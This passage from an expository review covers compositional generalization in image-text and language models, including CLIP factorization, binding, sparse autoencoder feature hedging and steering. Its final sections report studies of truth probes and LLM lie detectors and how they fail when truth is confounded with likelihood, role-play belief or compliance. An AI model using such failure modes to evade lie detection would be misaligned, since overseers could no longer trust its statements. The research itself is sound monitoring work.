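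A looser definition would change the second answer. In an appendix, Liang and colleagues count a representation as factorized if some invertible recoding would give each factor its own part. The pair hue + size and hue − size then qualifies, as do the mixed codes that Träuble and colleagues could largely separate with a linear regression. Under this definition, some form of separation may well be necessary for a network to handle new combinations. But knowing that a representation meets the definition would be of little help in predicting whether the network will succeed, because the layers that use the representation can still fail on every unseen combination.

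## Large image models and image-text models

The networks in the controlled experiments learned from simple images whose factors the researchers had chosen, whereas large image-text models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. Captions use separate words for separate factors, which gives a model evidence that unlabelled pictures lack. For example, "red" occurs with fire engines, apples and shoes, which suggests that colour is a separate property and that "red" describes it.

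Captions also omit most of what a picture shows and reflect the world's regularities. Nearly all the dogs people photograph have four legs, and people have no reason to mention this in a caption. Watches in advertisements usually show about ten past ten, so a caption such as "gold watch" does not help a model learn that the position of the hands is a separate property.

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, has two networks. One turns images into vectors, called embeddings, and the other turns captions into embeddings of the same length. Training moves each image's embedding toward that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares the picture's embedding with those of candidate captions, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the closest.

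### Factors that captions omit or get wrong

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, modeled captions that may omit some factors altogether and sometimes give wrong values for others, such as describing a black cat as red. They proved that, with unlimited data and embeddings whose length equals the number of factors that captions always give correctly, this kind of training produces embeddings that preserve exactly those factors and drop the rest.

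The training objective has two parts, and each explains half of this result. The first pulls the embeddings of an image and its caption together. If captions never mention a cat's size, the caption network cannot encode it, so an image embedding that changed with size would often fail to match the caption's embedding. An unreliable colour word causes the same problem. The second part spreads the embeddings out as evenly as possible, which requires them to keep every factor that can be determined from both the image and the caption.

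The theorem guarantees that the surviving factors can be recovered as a group, but not that they can be separated. If captions always give hue and size, the embeddings preserve both but may still mix them, as the rotated codes did. The theorem's assumptions allow factors to depend on one another, but rule out size being an exact function of hue.

Cai and colleagues tested this on photographs of a robot arm, with captions they generated from the true factors. When captions omitted a factor, or gave it a wrong value 90% of the time, a classifier could not recover it from the image embeddings. On a scale where 0 is chance, the classifier scored at least 0.8, and mostly close to 1, for factors that captions always gave correctly. In another collection, where the factors influenced one another, some omitted factors were partly predictable from those in the captions.

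Web captions are less systematic. LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million captioned images. On average, 2.16% of its captions mention a given colour and 1.63% a given object, but only 0.0118% mention a given kind of photo editing. Versions of CLIP trained on this collection recognised animals and objects well, but emotions and personality traits much less well. This fits the theorem, but emotions are also harder to judge from a photograph than animals, and every group of concepts appeared in some captions.

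### Embeddings that are sums

A caption network could give "red car" a vector unrelated to its vectors for "red house" and "blue car". Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, found that CLIP's caption embeddings are often close to sums of one vector for each factor value. They call embeddings *linearly factored* if they are exactly such sums. An example with two numbers per embedding shows the pattern:

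| | Car | House |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (3, 1) | (4, 5) |
| Blue | (1, 2) | (2, 6) |

Changing "blue" to "red" adds (2, −1) whether the object is a car or a house. The embeddings of "red car", "blue car", "red house" and "blue house" average (2.5, 3.5), and the two red ones average (3.5, 3). Trager and colleagues call the difference, (1, −0.5), the "ideal word" for red. The ideal word for car, computed the same way, is (−0.5, −2). Adding both to the overall average gives (3, 1), the embedding of "red car". For real embeddings, which are not exact sums, the same averages give the closest approximation.

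An ideal word can differ from the embedding of the actual word. In the phrase "green house", for example, the second word affects the meaning of the first. Trager and colleagues calculated an ideal word for green by averaging over several objects. Given this and the ideal word for house, an image generator produced images of houses coloured green.

Linear factorization is equivalent to a statement about probability. CLIP treats the probability of a caption, given a picture, as proportional to exp(*u* · *v*), where *u* is the caption's embedding, *v* is the picture's, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If *u* is a sum, the exponential becomes a product:

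exp((*u*₀ + *u*(red) + *u*(car)) · *v*) = exp(*u*₀ · *v*) × exp(*u*(red) · *v*) × exp(*u*(car) · *v*).

Under the model, colour and object are then independent given the picture. For a picture with the embedding (1, 0), the four captions in the table have scores of 3, 4, 1 and 2, reading along the rows. The odds of red against blue are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, for both cars and houses. Trager and colleagues also prove the converse if the picture embeddings span the whole space.

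This condition is much weaker than independence in the world. Fire engines may nearly always be red, but someone looking at a clear photograph of one can see its colour and its type separately, so they learn nothing more about the colour from being told the type.

The approximation is good enough to be useful. On MIT-States, a collection of objects in different states, it replaced 28,175 caption embeddings with 360 vectors and raised the share of correct attribute–object pairs from 7.7% to 11.5%. But on a collection of shoes, the share fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. On the Waterbirds pictures, Trager and colleagues averaged the caption embeddings for each type of bird over backgrounds, which raised accuracy on the worst group from 45.3% to 64.6% without further training.

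### Why stable predictions need right angles

These results show that sums occur, but a model might generalize without them. Uselis and colleagues, whose smallest training sets resemble Hume's three objects, asked what embeddings must look like if generalization succeeds. They keep the image network fixed and train a linear classifier for each property. They then require three things:

- **Divisibility:** the classifiers can assign some possible embedding to every combination of properties.
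- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations are correct on all combinations.
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different permitted sets give each object the same probabilities.

They prove that, for two-valued properties and standard training, the embeddings must be sums, and changes in different properties must move them in perpendicular directions. Two possible sets of embeddings for the coloured shapes show why the right angles matter:

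| Object | Slanted | Rectangular |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red square | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Blue circle | (4, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Blue square | (4, 5) | (4, 4) |

In both sets, each object's representation is the sum of a colour part and a shape part. With enough training, gradient descent moves a classifier's boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. In the slanted set, a colour classifier trained without the blue square ends up with a vertical boundary, because the blue circle lies directly across from the line of red objects. Without the blue circle, the closest objects of different colours are the two squares, and the boundary tilts because it crosses the line between them at a right angle. In the rectangular set, the boundary is vertical whichever object is missing.

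Both boundaries in the slanted set put all four objects on the correct side. Only their probabilities differ, so right angles are needed for stability, not accuracy. Uselis and colleagues accept that correct classification alone does not require embeddings to be sums either. The claim in their title that compositional generalization "requires" this structure is true under their definition, but not if generalization only means getting new combinations right.

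Divisibility alone requires embeddings to have at least as many dimensions as there are properties, however many values each property has. For example, three two-valued properties have eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are not enough.

### How closely current models fit

Uselis and colleagues then tested CLIP, several CLIP variants, SigLIP (a similar model with a different training objective) and DINO, which learns from images without captions. They used images of simple shapes, a robot arm and rendered animals in various settings. For each factor value, they averaged the embeddings of all images with that value, then checked how well sums of these averages reproduced the individual embeddings.

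The embeddings were first rescaled so that no direction dominated the result. In an artificial example, embeddings that held no information about one of two properties scored 0.991 out of 1 before rescaling and 0.564 afterwards.

| Measure | Pretrained models | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation that sums explain | 0.4–0.6 | 0.12–0.42 |
| Overlap between directions for different properties (0 is a right angle) | 0.09–0.12 | 0.32 on average |

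The directions that represent different factors in these models are therefore fairly close to orthogonal, but adding one vector per factor explains only about half of the variation in the representations. DINO, which is trained without captions, shows the same structure, so captions are not necessary for it.

To test the link with generalization, Uselis and colleagues trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. On all three collections, models whose embeddings were closer to sums were more accurate on the unseen combinations. The trend held when they trained on anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, although it flattened where most models were almost perfect. This doesn't show that the structure causes the accuracy, since better training might improve both.

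The combinations in this test were new to the classifiers but not necessarily to the pretrained networks. A further test reduces this problem. It used captions instead of trained classifiers, along with two image collections that came out after CLIP and contain many unnatural combinations. The same trend appeared.

### Which object has which property

A picture of a red car beside a blue house contains the same colours and objects as a picture of a blue car beside a red house. If caption embeddings are exact sums, no picture embedding can match both correct captions better than both incorrect ones. In the earlier example, "red car" and "blue house" add up to (5, 7), and so do "blue car" and "red house". Kernel models could not solve Lippl and Stachenfeld's matching task for the same reason.

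*Binding* is the ability to tell which properties belong to the same object. CLIP does this badly when matching images with captions, but a classifier trained only on its image embeddings can usually tell which object has which property. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) aims to explain this difference.

They found that the embedding of a scene with two objects is close to a sum of two object vectors. Each object vector is mostly a sum of property vectors, plus a remainder specific to that combination. They subtracted each kind of vector from CLIP's image embeddings and trained new classifiers on what was left:

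| Vectors removed | Accuracy on properties | Accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Property vectors | 5% | 85% |
| Object vectors | 2% | 1% |

The remainder is therefore enough to identify most objects. But it helps little in matching pictures with captions unless both networks construct it the same way, including for objects neither has seen.

Uselis and colleagues tested whether CLIP follows a reusable rule by training small networks to predict its embeddings from lists of properties. They then tested the networks on scenes made only of objects left out of training. Once training covered more than 30% of the objects, the properties present could be identified from the predicted embeddings with over 80% accuracy. For image embeddings, however, accuracy on objects never exceeded 20%. CLIP seems to have learned a separate remainder for each familiar combination, although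 a rule too complex for these small networks would produce the same results.

The general design does not have this limit. The same researchers trained pairs of networks from scratch on artificial scenes, again testing them on objects absent from training. With 400 possible objects, the networks had to be trained on about half of them before they could bind properties in new ones. With 125,000 possible objects, performance rose from below chance to almost perfect as the share used in training went from 30% to 40%. The larger set therefore required a smaller share of its objects in training, but the number required rose from about 200 to about 50,000.

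The successful networks appeared to multiply properties as well as add them. Multiplication can distinguish scenes that addition cannot. If red is 2, blue 3, car 5 and house 7, a red car and a blue house give 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31, while a blue car and a red house give 3 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 29. This is compatible with the earlier case for sums, because an embedding can contain both a sum that identifies each property and a product that identifies how they are paired. However, most of the experiments gave the networks lists of symbols instead of pictures, and none used captions from the web.

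### Common objects in uncommon pairs

Web data make some pairs of objects common and others rare. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how this affects CLIP. For every pair of words in the LAION-400M captions, they calculated

log(*p*(both words) / (*p*(first word) × *p*(second word))).

If two words each appear in 1% of captions, they would appear together in 0.01% of captions by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.1%, the ratio is 10. The score distinguishes rare pairs from rare words, since two common words can still form a rare pair.

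Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images of such pairs and asked a version of CLIP trained on those captions to name one of the two objects. Average accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with the score. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher on the 5% of images with the highest scores than on the 5% with the lowest. Because an image generator might draw unusual pairs less clearly, they also tested real photographs with small pictures of other objects pasted onto them. There the correlation was 0.75 and the difference in accuracy was 10 points.

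*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) seems to suggest the opposite. The study tested a CLIP model on photographs and captions whose objects had never all occurred together in the model's training data. The model did about as well on these combinations as on familiar ones when it searched for the photograph that matched a caption, and slightly worse when it searched for the caption that matched a photograph.

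Wiedemer and colleagues found that CLIP's performance rose with the geometric mean of how often each object had appeared in training. If one object appeared 100 times and another a million times, the geometric mean is 10,000, compared with an ordinary average of about 500,000, so the rarer object limits performance. They conclude that CLIP learns each object independently and can recombine them.

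The two results conflict less than they seem to. A search counted as successful if the right photograph was among the first ten results, which may require recognising only one distinctive object. A combination of three objects also counted as new even if every two of them had appeared together. Qu and Xie's test is more sensitive to one object interfering with the recognition of another. CLIP probably handles most new pairs of objects, with lower accuracy for unusual pairs, but neither study tested binding.

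### Animals with an extra leg

If nearly every dog in the training data has four legs, a model can answer "How many legs does this dog have?" by recognising the dog, without counting. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested this with images of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. Five models that answer questions about images gave the correct number of legs 2.12% of the time, and 94.14% of their wrong answers were the usual number for the animal.

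The paper concludes that the models rely mostly on memorised knowledge. The errors fit this, but the models would also answer four for a five-legged dog if they counted the legs and missed one. They did slightly worse on birds, whose legs are thinner, so poor vision may be part of the problem. Images of animals with a leg missing would separate the two explanations, since a model shown a three-legged dog would answer two if it missed a leg and four if it relied on memory.

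*CounterCount* (2026) also uses images in which the number of an object's parts, such as ears or wheels, differs from the usual number. It traces the problem to the language models on which image-question systems are built, whose bias toward the usual number can override what the image shows. Qu and Xie found a related bias in LLaVA, which combines CLIP's image network with a language model. LLaVA tended to answer "Yes" to questions about things that often occur together, whether or not that was correct. The leg-counting figures come from models available by early 2025, and newer models may do better.

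### The case for and against scale

The best argument for scale is that larger image collections contain more combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues found that larger collections generally missed a smaller share of the test combinations, and that models did better on the missing combinations when the objects in them appeared more often in training. The artificial binding experiments also suggest that an ability can appear quite suddenly once training covers enough combinations.

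But the number of word combinations grows much faster than any collection of captions can. The 21,718 common words in Qu and Xie's analysis form about 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion triples, compared with 400 million captions. Larger models trained on the same data narrowed the gap between common and rare pairs only slightly, from 14.8 points for the smallest model to 13.4 for the largest.

Training on chosen exceptions worked better, but only for images similar to the training examples. When Qu and Xie trained CLIP further on photographs with pasted objects, the gap fell from 10 points to 1 on new photographs of that kind but barely changed on their generated images.

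More pictures help mainly when they add missing or rare combinations, as in the small-scale experiments on diversity. Another million ordinary photographs of dogs would include very few dogs with five legs. More captions of the usual kind also would not help with factors that people never mention. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend more detailed and consistent captions, which would add information about the pictures a model already has.

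## Language models and the features read from them

Captions mostly describe things someone has photographed, but other text can describe things that never happened. A physics exercise can mention a steel rod that stays the same length as it warms, and a novel can contain a dog with five legs. In James's world, where all cold things are wet, a story about a cold, dry stone would show readers that "cold" and "wet" are different properties, although no such stone exists. The story's author would have had to imagine the difference first, so text mainly passes on distinctions that some writer has already drawn.

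Some properties of text also tend to occur together. Scientific articles use the passive voice more than novels do, most printed sentences are both grammatical and plausible, and people mostly write what they believe. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in such text, so these properties appear together in its training data far more often than apart.

### New combinations of familiar words

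Much of the work on new combinations in text goes back to SCAN, a set of artificial commands that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. A network reads a command such as "jump twice" and must produce the matching actions, here two jumps. The networks of the time learned the training commands well but failed on new combinations of familiar parts, as An and Du (2026) recount in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*. Results were similar on COGS, a later test with more natural sentences, where Transformers scored 96–99% on sentences like those in training and 16–35% on new kinds.

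*When Does Disentanglement Enable Compositional Generalization?* attributes failures of compositional generalization to encoders that mix up which word is present with how it relates to the others. On SCAN's test of the word "jump", a network designed to keep the two apart scored 99.2% with four supporting examples, and an ordinary one scored 38.3%. The method also used extra labels and grammar-guided splitting of test commands, so the separation may not explain the whole improvement. The paper reports a correlation of about 0.9 between separation and accuracy, but from only four tests. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in ten.

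An and Du looked for a sign of failure inside the network. In algebra, a homomorphism is a map that preserves an operation, so that *f*(*x* ∗ *y*) = *f*(*x*) · *f*(*y*). For example, doubling preserves addition because doubling 3 + 4 gives the same result as adding 6 and 8. If a network's representations worked this way, the same rule for "twice" would turn the representation of "jump" into that of "jump twice" and the representation of "walk" into that of "walk twice". *Homomorphism error* is the average distance between the network's representation of a combined expression and the one a fitted rule predicts from the representations of its parts. An and Du fit three kinds of rule, from a linear one to a small neural network, and average their errors.

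Small transformers were trained on commands made from actions, the modifiers "twice" and "thrice", and the connector "then". In the main experiment, the training commands also contained meaningless words, as in "foo jump bar thrice then look baz". The test commands had no such words, but they contained five to twelve actions instead of at most two. As the number of inserted words rose from 0 to 15, accuracy fell from about 47% to 42% and the error for modifiers rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, while the error for "then" hardly changed. A curve relating accuracy to the error for modifiers explained 73% of the variation in accuracy.

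The measure predicted failure over a range of only five percentage points, and the inserted words may have affected the error and the accuracy separately. An and Du addressed this by penalising the error during training. The penalty lowered the error and improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but it is hard to tell what the penalty changed. In this version, the fitted rule receives the representations of both words, "jump" and "twice", and must produce their average. A rule that averaged its two inputs would have no error, whatever the network had learned about "twice".

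### Directions and pairs of words

Many researchers think that language models represent each factor as a direction, a claim known as the *linear representation hypothesis*. CLIP's caption embeddings have roughly this structure. In the classic example with single words, the representation of "king" minus that of "queen" is close to the representation of "man" minus that of "woman". The two words in each counterfactual pair are meant to differ only in gender.

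If the hypothesis holds, adding the difference to another representation, called *steering*, should change the gender in the model's output. A linear classifier trained on the representations, called a *probe*, should also distinguish the two values.

The pairs have to vary enough for this to work. "Walk" and "walked" differ in tense, as do "jump" and "jumped", but both past forms also end in "-ed". Nobody could tell from these pairs alone whether the shared direction represents the tense or the ending. Adding "sing" and "sang" would help, because their tense differs but "sang" doesn't end in "-ed".

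In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason to expect such directions in a model that only predicts the next token. They suppose that hidden concepts with discrete values, such as topic or tense, generate both the text so far, *x*, and the next token, *y*, and that *x* and *y* are independent once the concepts are fixed. The model gives each token a score *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*), where *f*(*x*) is its representation of the text and *g*(*y*) is a vector for the token. The scores determine the probabilities, so for any token *y* and a reference token *y*₀,

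*f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)) = log *p*(*y*|*x*) − log *p*(*y*₀|*x*).

With as many of these equations as *f*(*x*) has entries, and token vectors that differ in enough directions, we can solve for *f*(*x*). The representation is therefore a linear function of the log probabilities of tokens. To get from tokens to concepts, take any combination *c* of concept values. Bayes' rule gives

log *p*(*y*|*x*) = log *p*(*y*|*c*) + log *p*(*c*|*x*) − log *p*(*c*|*x*, *y*).

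We can average this over all combinations, weighting each by how probable it is given *y*. The first term on the right then becomes a constant for each token, and the theorem's assumptions make the last one negligible. What remains is

*f*(*x*) ≈ *A* · [log *p*(*c*|*x*) for every combination *c*] + *b*,

where *A* is a fixed matrix and *b* a fixed vector.

The result requires a model that predicts perfectly after unlimited training, and text that almost reveals its concepts. It also requires the tokens in the equations to point to nearly the same concepts. This last condition is awkward because the concepts enter *A* only through differences in what the tokens reveal. The smaller those differences are, the less the representation has to reflect the concepts.

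Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't give each concept a separate part of the representation, because *A* can mix them. Ahuja and colleagues faced roughly the same ambiguity before they used independent support to rule out weighted sums. Combinations of concepts that never occur must also be left off the list, because their probability is zero in every context and zero has no logarithm. If two concepts always occurred together, the remaining combinations would not show that there were two.

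Liu and colleagues note that even people find it hard to write sentences that differ in exactly one concept. They tested their theory on an existing set of 27 counterfactual pairs, each differing in one two-valued concept. For each concept, they computed the difference between the paired representations and trained a linear classifier. They scaled the differences and the classifiers' weight vectors to length 1, then took the dot product of every difference with every weight vector. In the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek-R1 model families, the products were near 1 when both vectors belonged to the same concept and much lower otherwise, as the theory predicted.

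This test is fairly easy to pass because the same pairs supplied both the differences and the classifiers, and a classifier trained to tell the two ends of a pair apart tends to point from one end to the other. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The products would probably look much the same if a "past tense" direction tracked the suffix "-ed" instead of tense.

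### Two features and one unit

Probes and pairs work only for factors that someone has already named. A *sparse autoencoder* is supposed to find the factors in a trained model without labels. Its encoder turns the model's internal state *a*, a list of 2,304 numbers in Google's Gemma-2-2B, into the activity of many units, only a few of which are active at once. Its decoder rebuilds the state by adding up one direction for each active unit, weighted by its activity:

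*u* = σ(*E*(*a* − *b*) + *c*) and *â* = *Du* + *b*.

Here σ typically sets negative values to zero, the columns of *D* are the units' directions, and *b* and *c* are learned offsets. Training reduces the squared distance between *a* and *â*, and either penalises the units' activity or limits how many are active. Researchers hope that each unit will then respond to one factor.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show how this goes wrong when factors are correlated and units are scarce. In their simplest case, a state contains two perpendicular features of length 1, and the second occurs only with the first. Call them "animal" and "dog". Suppose that 30% of states contain only "animal", 10% contain both, and the rest contain neither. The autoencoder has a single unit, which can represent a state only as a point on the line along its direction. The table gives the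 squared error for three directions:

| Direction of the unit | "Animal" alone | "Animal" and "dog" | Average over all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" only | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.96 "animal" + 0.29 "dog" | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |
| Equal parts | 0.50 | 0 | 0.150 |

We would like the unit to point at "animal", but the mixture in the second row has the lowest error of any direction. To find it, let θ be the angle between the unit and "animal". The average error is

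0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ),

which is smallest when tan 2θ = 2 × 0.1/0.3, or θ ≈ 17°. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature hedging*, because the unit covers part of each feature instead of all of one. It is a relative of the split credit in linear models. In one of their trained autoencoders, where 20% of states contained only the first feature and 5% contained both, the unit's share of the second was about a quarter of its share of the first. The same formula gives 0.24.

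A stronger penalty on activity does not remove "dog" from the unit for "animal". "Dog" never occurs without "animal", so including it never makes the unit fire more often. The penalty can help when each feature sometimes occurs without the other. If two features occur together less often than chance would predict, the unit for one picks up a negative amount of the other, and the penalty doesn't help there either.

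Adding units helps the autoencoder separate correlated features. When Chanin and colleagues gave it two units for two such features, it recovered both perfectly, whether the correlation was positive or negative, so correlation alone did not prevent recovery. But each feature in that experiment sometimes occurred without the other. If the two had always occurred together, a single unit combining them equally would have reconstructed every state without error, so a second unit would not have improved the reconstruction.

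Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, but Chanin and colleagues think it almost certainly has more features than any current autoencoder has units. To look for hedging, they added 64 units to existing autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and trained the original and enlarged versions on the same additional text. If an old unit had been covering part of a feature that a new unit took over, the old unit should lose that part. They measured how far the old units had moved along the new units' directions and subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging fell steeply as the number of units rose from 128 to 65,536, but it never reached zero. In one case, a new unit responded to stylesheet links in web pages, and the old unit that lost most to it had responded to "rel", an attribute used in such links.

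Widening an autoencoder also makes another problem worse. A unit for "cities in the USA" may not activate for New York and Detroit because more specific units respond to those cities instead. Chanin and colleagues also cite a warning that an autoencoder may learn a unit for "red triangle" alongside "red" and "triangle", since one active unit is sparser than two. That unit would combine factors that someone looking for separate factors wants to keep apart.

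Liu and colleagues compared the units of four kinds of autoencoder with the classifiers from their 27 pairs. Even the best-matching units had an average correlation below 0.8 with the classifiers' outputs. The mismatch may come partly from the classifiers, which learned from very few examples.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

A unit that reliably detects one concept may still change several when its activation is increased. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* with 382,459 sentences generated from a grammar. Every sentence had a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The researchers could correlate these values by repeating some sentences more often, for example to make positive sentences more likely to be about science. They trained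 autoencoders and probes on the internal states of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, without changing the models themselves.

Detection continued to work well. Probes trained with labels began to get worse when the correlation passed 0.5, but they beat the autoencoders until it reached about 0.9. Most autoencoder units responded to only one concept. The autoencoders' main fault was that they tended to spread a concept over several units, usually about ten.

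One kind of autoencoder learned from the differences between paired sentences in which concepts shift. Its scores stayed steady even at a correlation of 1, which requires the further assumption that few concepts shift between paired sentences. The language models had also learned from ordinary text, in which positive sentiment and science often occur apart, so their internal states probably separated the two before the experiment began.

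For the steering test, the researchers took the unit that best detected each concept value, set it to five times its highest normal activity, and used probes on the model's final layer to measure what changed. They define the unit's selectivity as

change in its own concept / total change in all other concepts.

| Kind of autoencoder | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
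|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Fixed number of active units | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

These averages are low, but the measure is harsh. It compares a unit's effect on past tense with its summed effect on nine values of the other three concepts, so if each of those moved a third as much as the tense did, the score would be only 0.33. The best units scored up to 1.29. Selectivity was already poor at a correlation of 0.1, and stronger correlations had no consistent effect, so correlated training data cannot be the whole explanation.

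Turning up two units together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between units don't explain the lack of selectivity either. Additive effects make steering predictable, but a single unit can still change more than one concept. Suppose one unit adds 2 to the score for past tense and 1 to the score for passive voice, while another adds 3 to the score for passive voice. Together they add 4 to the passive score, but the first unit still changes both scores.

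### Angles as a warning

A model may have trouble using two concepts together if it represents them by nearly the same direction. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Adversarial Concept Search* to predict which combinations a model would get wrong before testing the model on any of them. Their method needs only the representations of the separate concepts, whereas An and Du's measure needs those of the combined expressions.

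Lu and colleagues score a set of *n* directions by how much they overlap, where the overlap of two directions is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. They add up each direction's overlaps with the others, take the largest total and divide it by *n*. Two perpendicular directions score 0, and two at 60 degrees score 0.25.

Overlap between two concepts' directions matters because a model's internal states are noisy. To read one concept without picking up the second, a later layer has to measure along a direction perpendicular to the second. If the cosine between the two concepts' directions is *r*, only √(1 − *r*²) of the first concept's signal remains in that perpendicular direction. Scaling the signal back to its original size multiplies the noise variance by 1/(1 − *r*²), the same factor by which correlated properties raise the number of examples a regression needs. The factor is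 1.3 at a cosine of 0.5 and 5.3 at 0.9.

Lu and colleagues first trained small transformers on SCAN. Each model saw 100,000 examples, drawn from between 4% and 80% of the possible commands. With few distinct commands, the representations clustered by role, such as actions and modifiers, and they spread out more evenly as the variety increased. In each model whose accuracy was not close to 0% or 100%, commands whose concepts overlapped more were harder.

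They then tested pretrained models on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, keeping only those for which the model could answer both steps separately. When they grouped the questions by overlap for Llama-3.2-3B, groups with more overlap tended to have lower accuracy (correlation −0.855). Models of 7 and 14 billion parameters gave similar results. The method also predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in another language, using each fact's representation in English and a set of directions for the other language. The one exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because that model had learned many facts directly in Chinese.

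Correlations between groups are usually much stronger than correlations between individual questions, so −0.855 shows a clear trend but doesn't mean that each answer could be predicted. For SCAN, the researchers ruled out command length and how often words occurred together as explanations. Ruling out such explanations is harder with pretrained models, whose training text may also contain some of the combined answers. The results therefore concern difficulty in combining facts, but not necessarily facts the model has never seen combined.

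### Truth and the things that go with it

Truth is the clearest practical case. Researchers train probes on true and false statements, hoping to detect when a language model produces something false. But people also accept most true statements, and models assign them high probability. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that its probes probably capture the overlap between accepted belief and fact.

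Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built a data set that can be used to study likelihood by itself. Its text has no factual content, and its labels mark words as likely or unlikely. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on these labels and tested them on true and false statements. Probes built from a new kind of internal measurement transferred better than ordinary ones, and the paper presents this as evidence that they capture the production of truthful statements. But the labels marked only likelihood, so the result could equally mean that the true statements were more likely than the false ones.

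A similar case in grammar is encouraging. Most grammatical sentences are also plausible, so a probe trained to recognise grammatical sentences could learn plausibility instead. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained such probes on only plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones. The probes did slightly worse but still worked, so they had not simply learned plausibility.

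*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that models do not separate the truth of factual statements from features such as whether a sentence is affirmative or negative until their middle layers, so a probe on an earlier layer may be partly detecting the word "not". Even in a familiar subject, a probe's accuracy could fall to chance when checking a statement required counting more than two items in a list.

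People in the past accepted some false statements as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models play historical characters, such as Charles Darwin. They compared false claims the character would have believed, such as "the aether carries light waves", with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Since all the claims are false, a probe that tracks only truth should treat both groups the same.

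With every method of inducing a character, role-play lowered the probes' scores for falsehoods the character accepted less than for those it rejected. Yet the accepted falsehoods still did not look true to the probes. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised their score by only 0.05, to 0.43. They had probably scored well above ordinary falsehoods before the training, which would make sense if the probe also responds to how reasonable a claim sounds. Training that made models broadly harmful had a larger effect, raising the scores of falsehoods about historical evils by 0.28.

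Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes under harder conditions. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered each question once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. As collected, the data had the same fault as the red circles and blue squares, because every true answer followed the assistant's instructions and every false one followed a character's. A probe could therefore classify every answer correctly just by detecting which instructions came before it. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both answers after the character's instructions, and many of the probes failed on these versions.

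To find out what the probes were following instead, they built three data sets in which truth and another property point in opposite directions:

| Property | How the test sets it against truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier examples reward false answers, which makes another false answer more likely |
| A character's belief | The character privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but may or may not express it |
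| Compliance | The model must give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers on offer are "(13)" and "[11]" |

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. All eight were linear and differed mainly in their training data, so the most likely cause is training data in which truth and these properties occurred together. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts and examples in which an answer conflicts with the instructions. It passed all three tests and was the best at separating true from false answers in role-play.

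That is good evidence for training on exceptions, but someone had to know which exceptions to write. The new probe could still be following an untested property, such as the model's own default answer. Von Klinski and colleagues wanted to detect departures from that default, so they discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong. As a result, truth and the default answer always agree in their data.

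Separating what is true from what the model takes to be true requires questions that the model gets wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers, including mistaken ones. The probes' scores did not always match whether an answer was correct, but they helped predict whether the model would retract it. The paper concludes that such probes may detect what the model takes to be true, which would make them useful for catching lies but much less useful for catching honest mistakes.

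## What people learn about things that always go together

Children learning verbs face much the same difficulty as the truth probes. When a dog chases a cat, the cat also flees from the dog, and when a girl gives her brother a ball, he receives it. A child who hears a new verb during such an event cannot tell from the event alone which of the two meanings the verb has.

Gleitman (1990), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings*, used such pairs to challenge the common view that children learn what a word means by noticing what is happening when people say it. She traced this view to the philosopher John Locke. She agreed that observation matters but argued that it could not be enough for verbs. She assumed that the child already has the ideas of chasing and fleeing, so her argument concerns which idea a word names and does not explain how anyone discovers that there are two.

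### Watching more events

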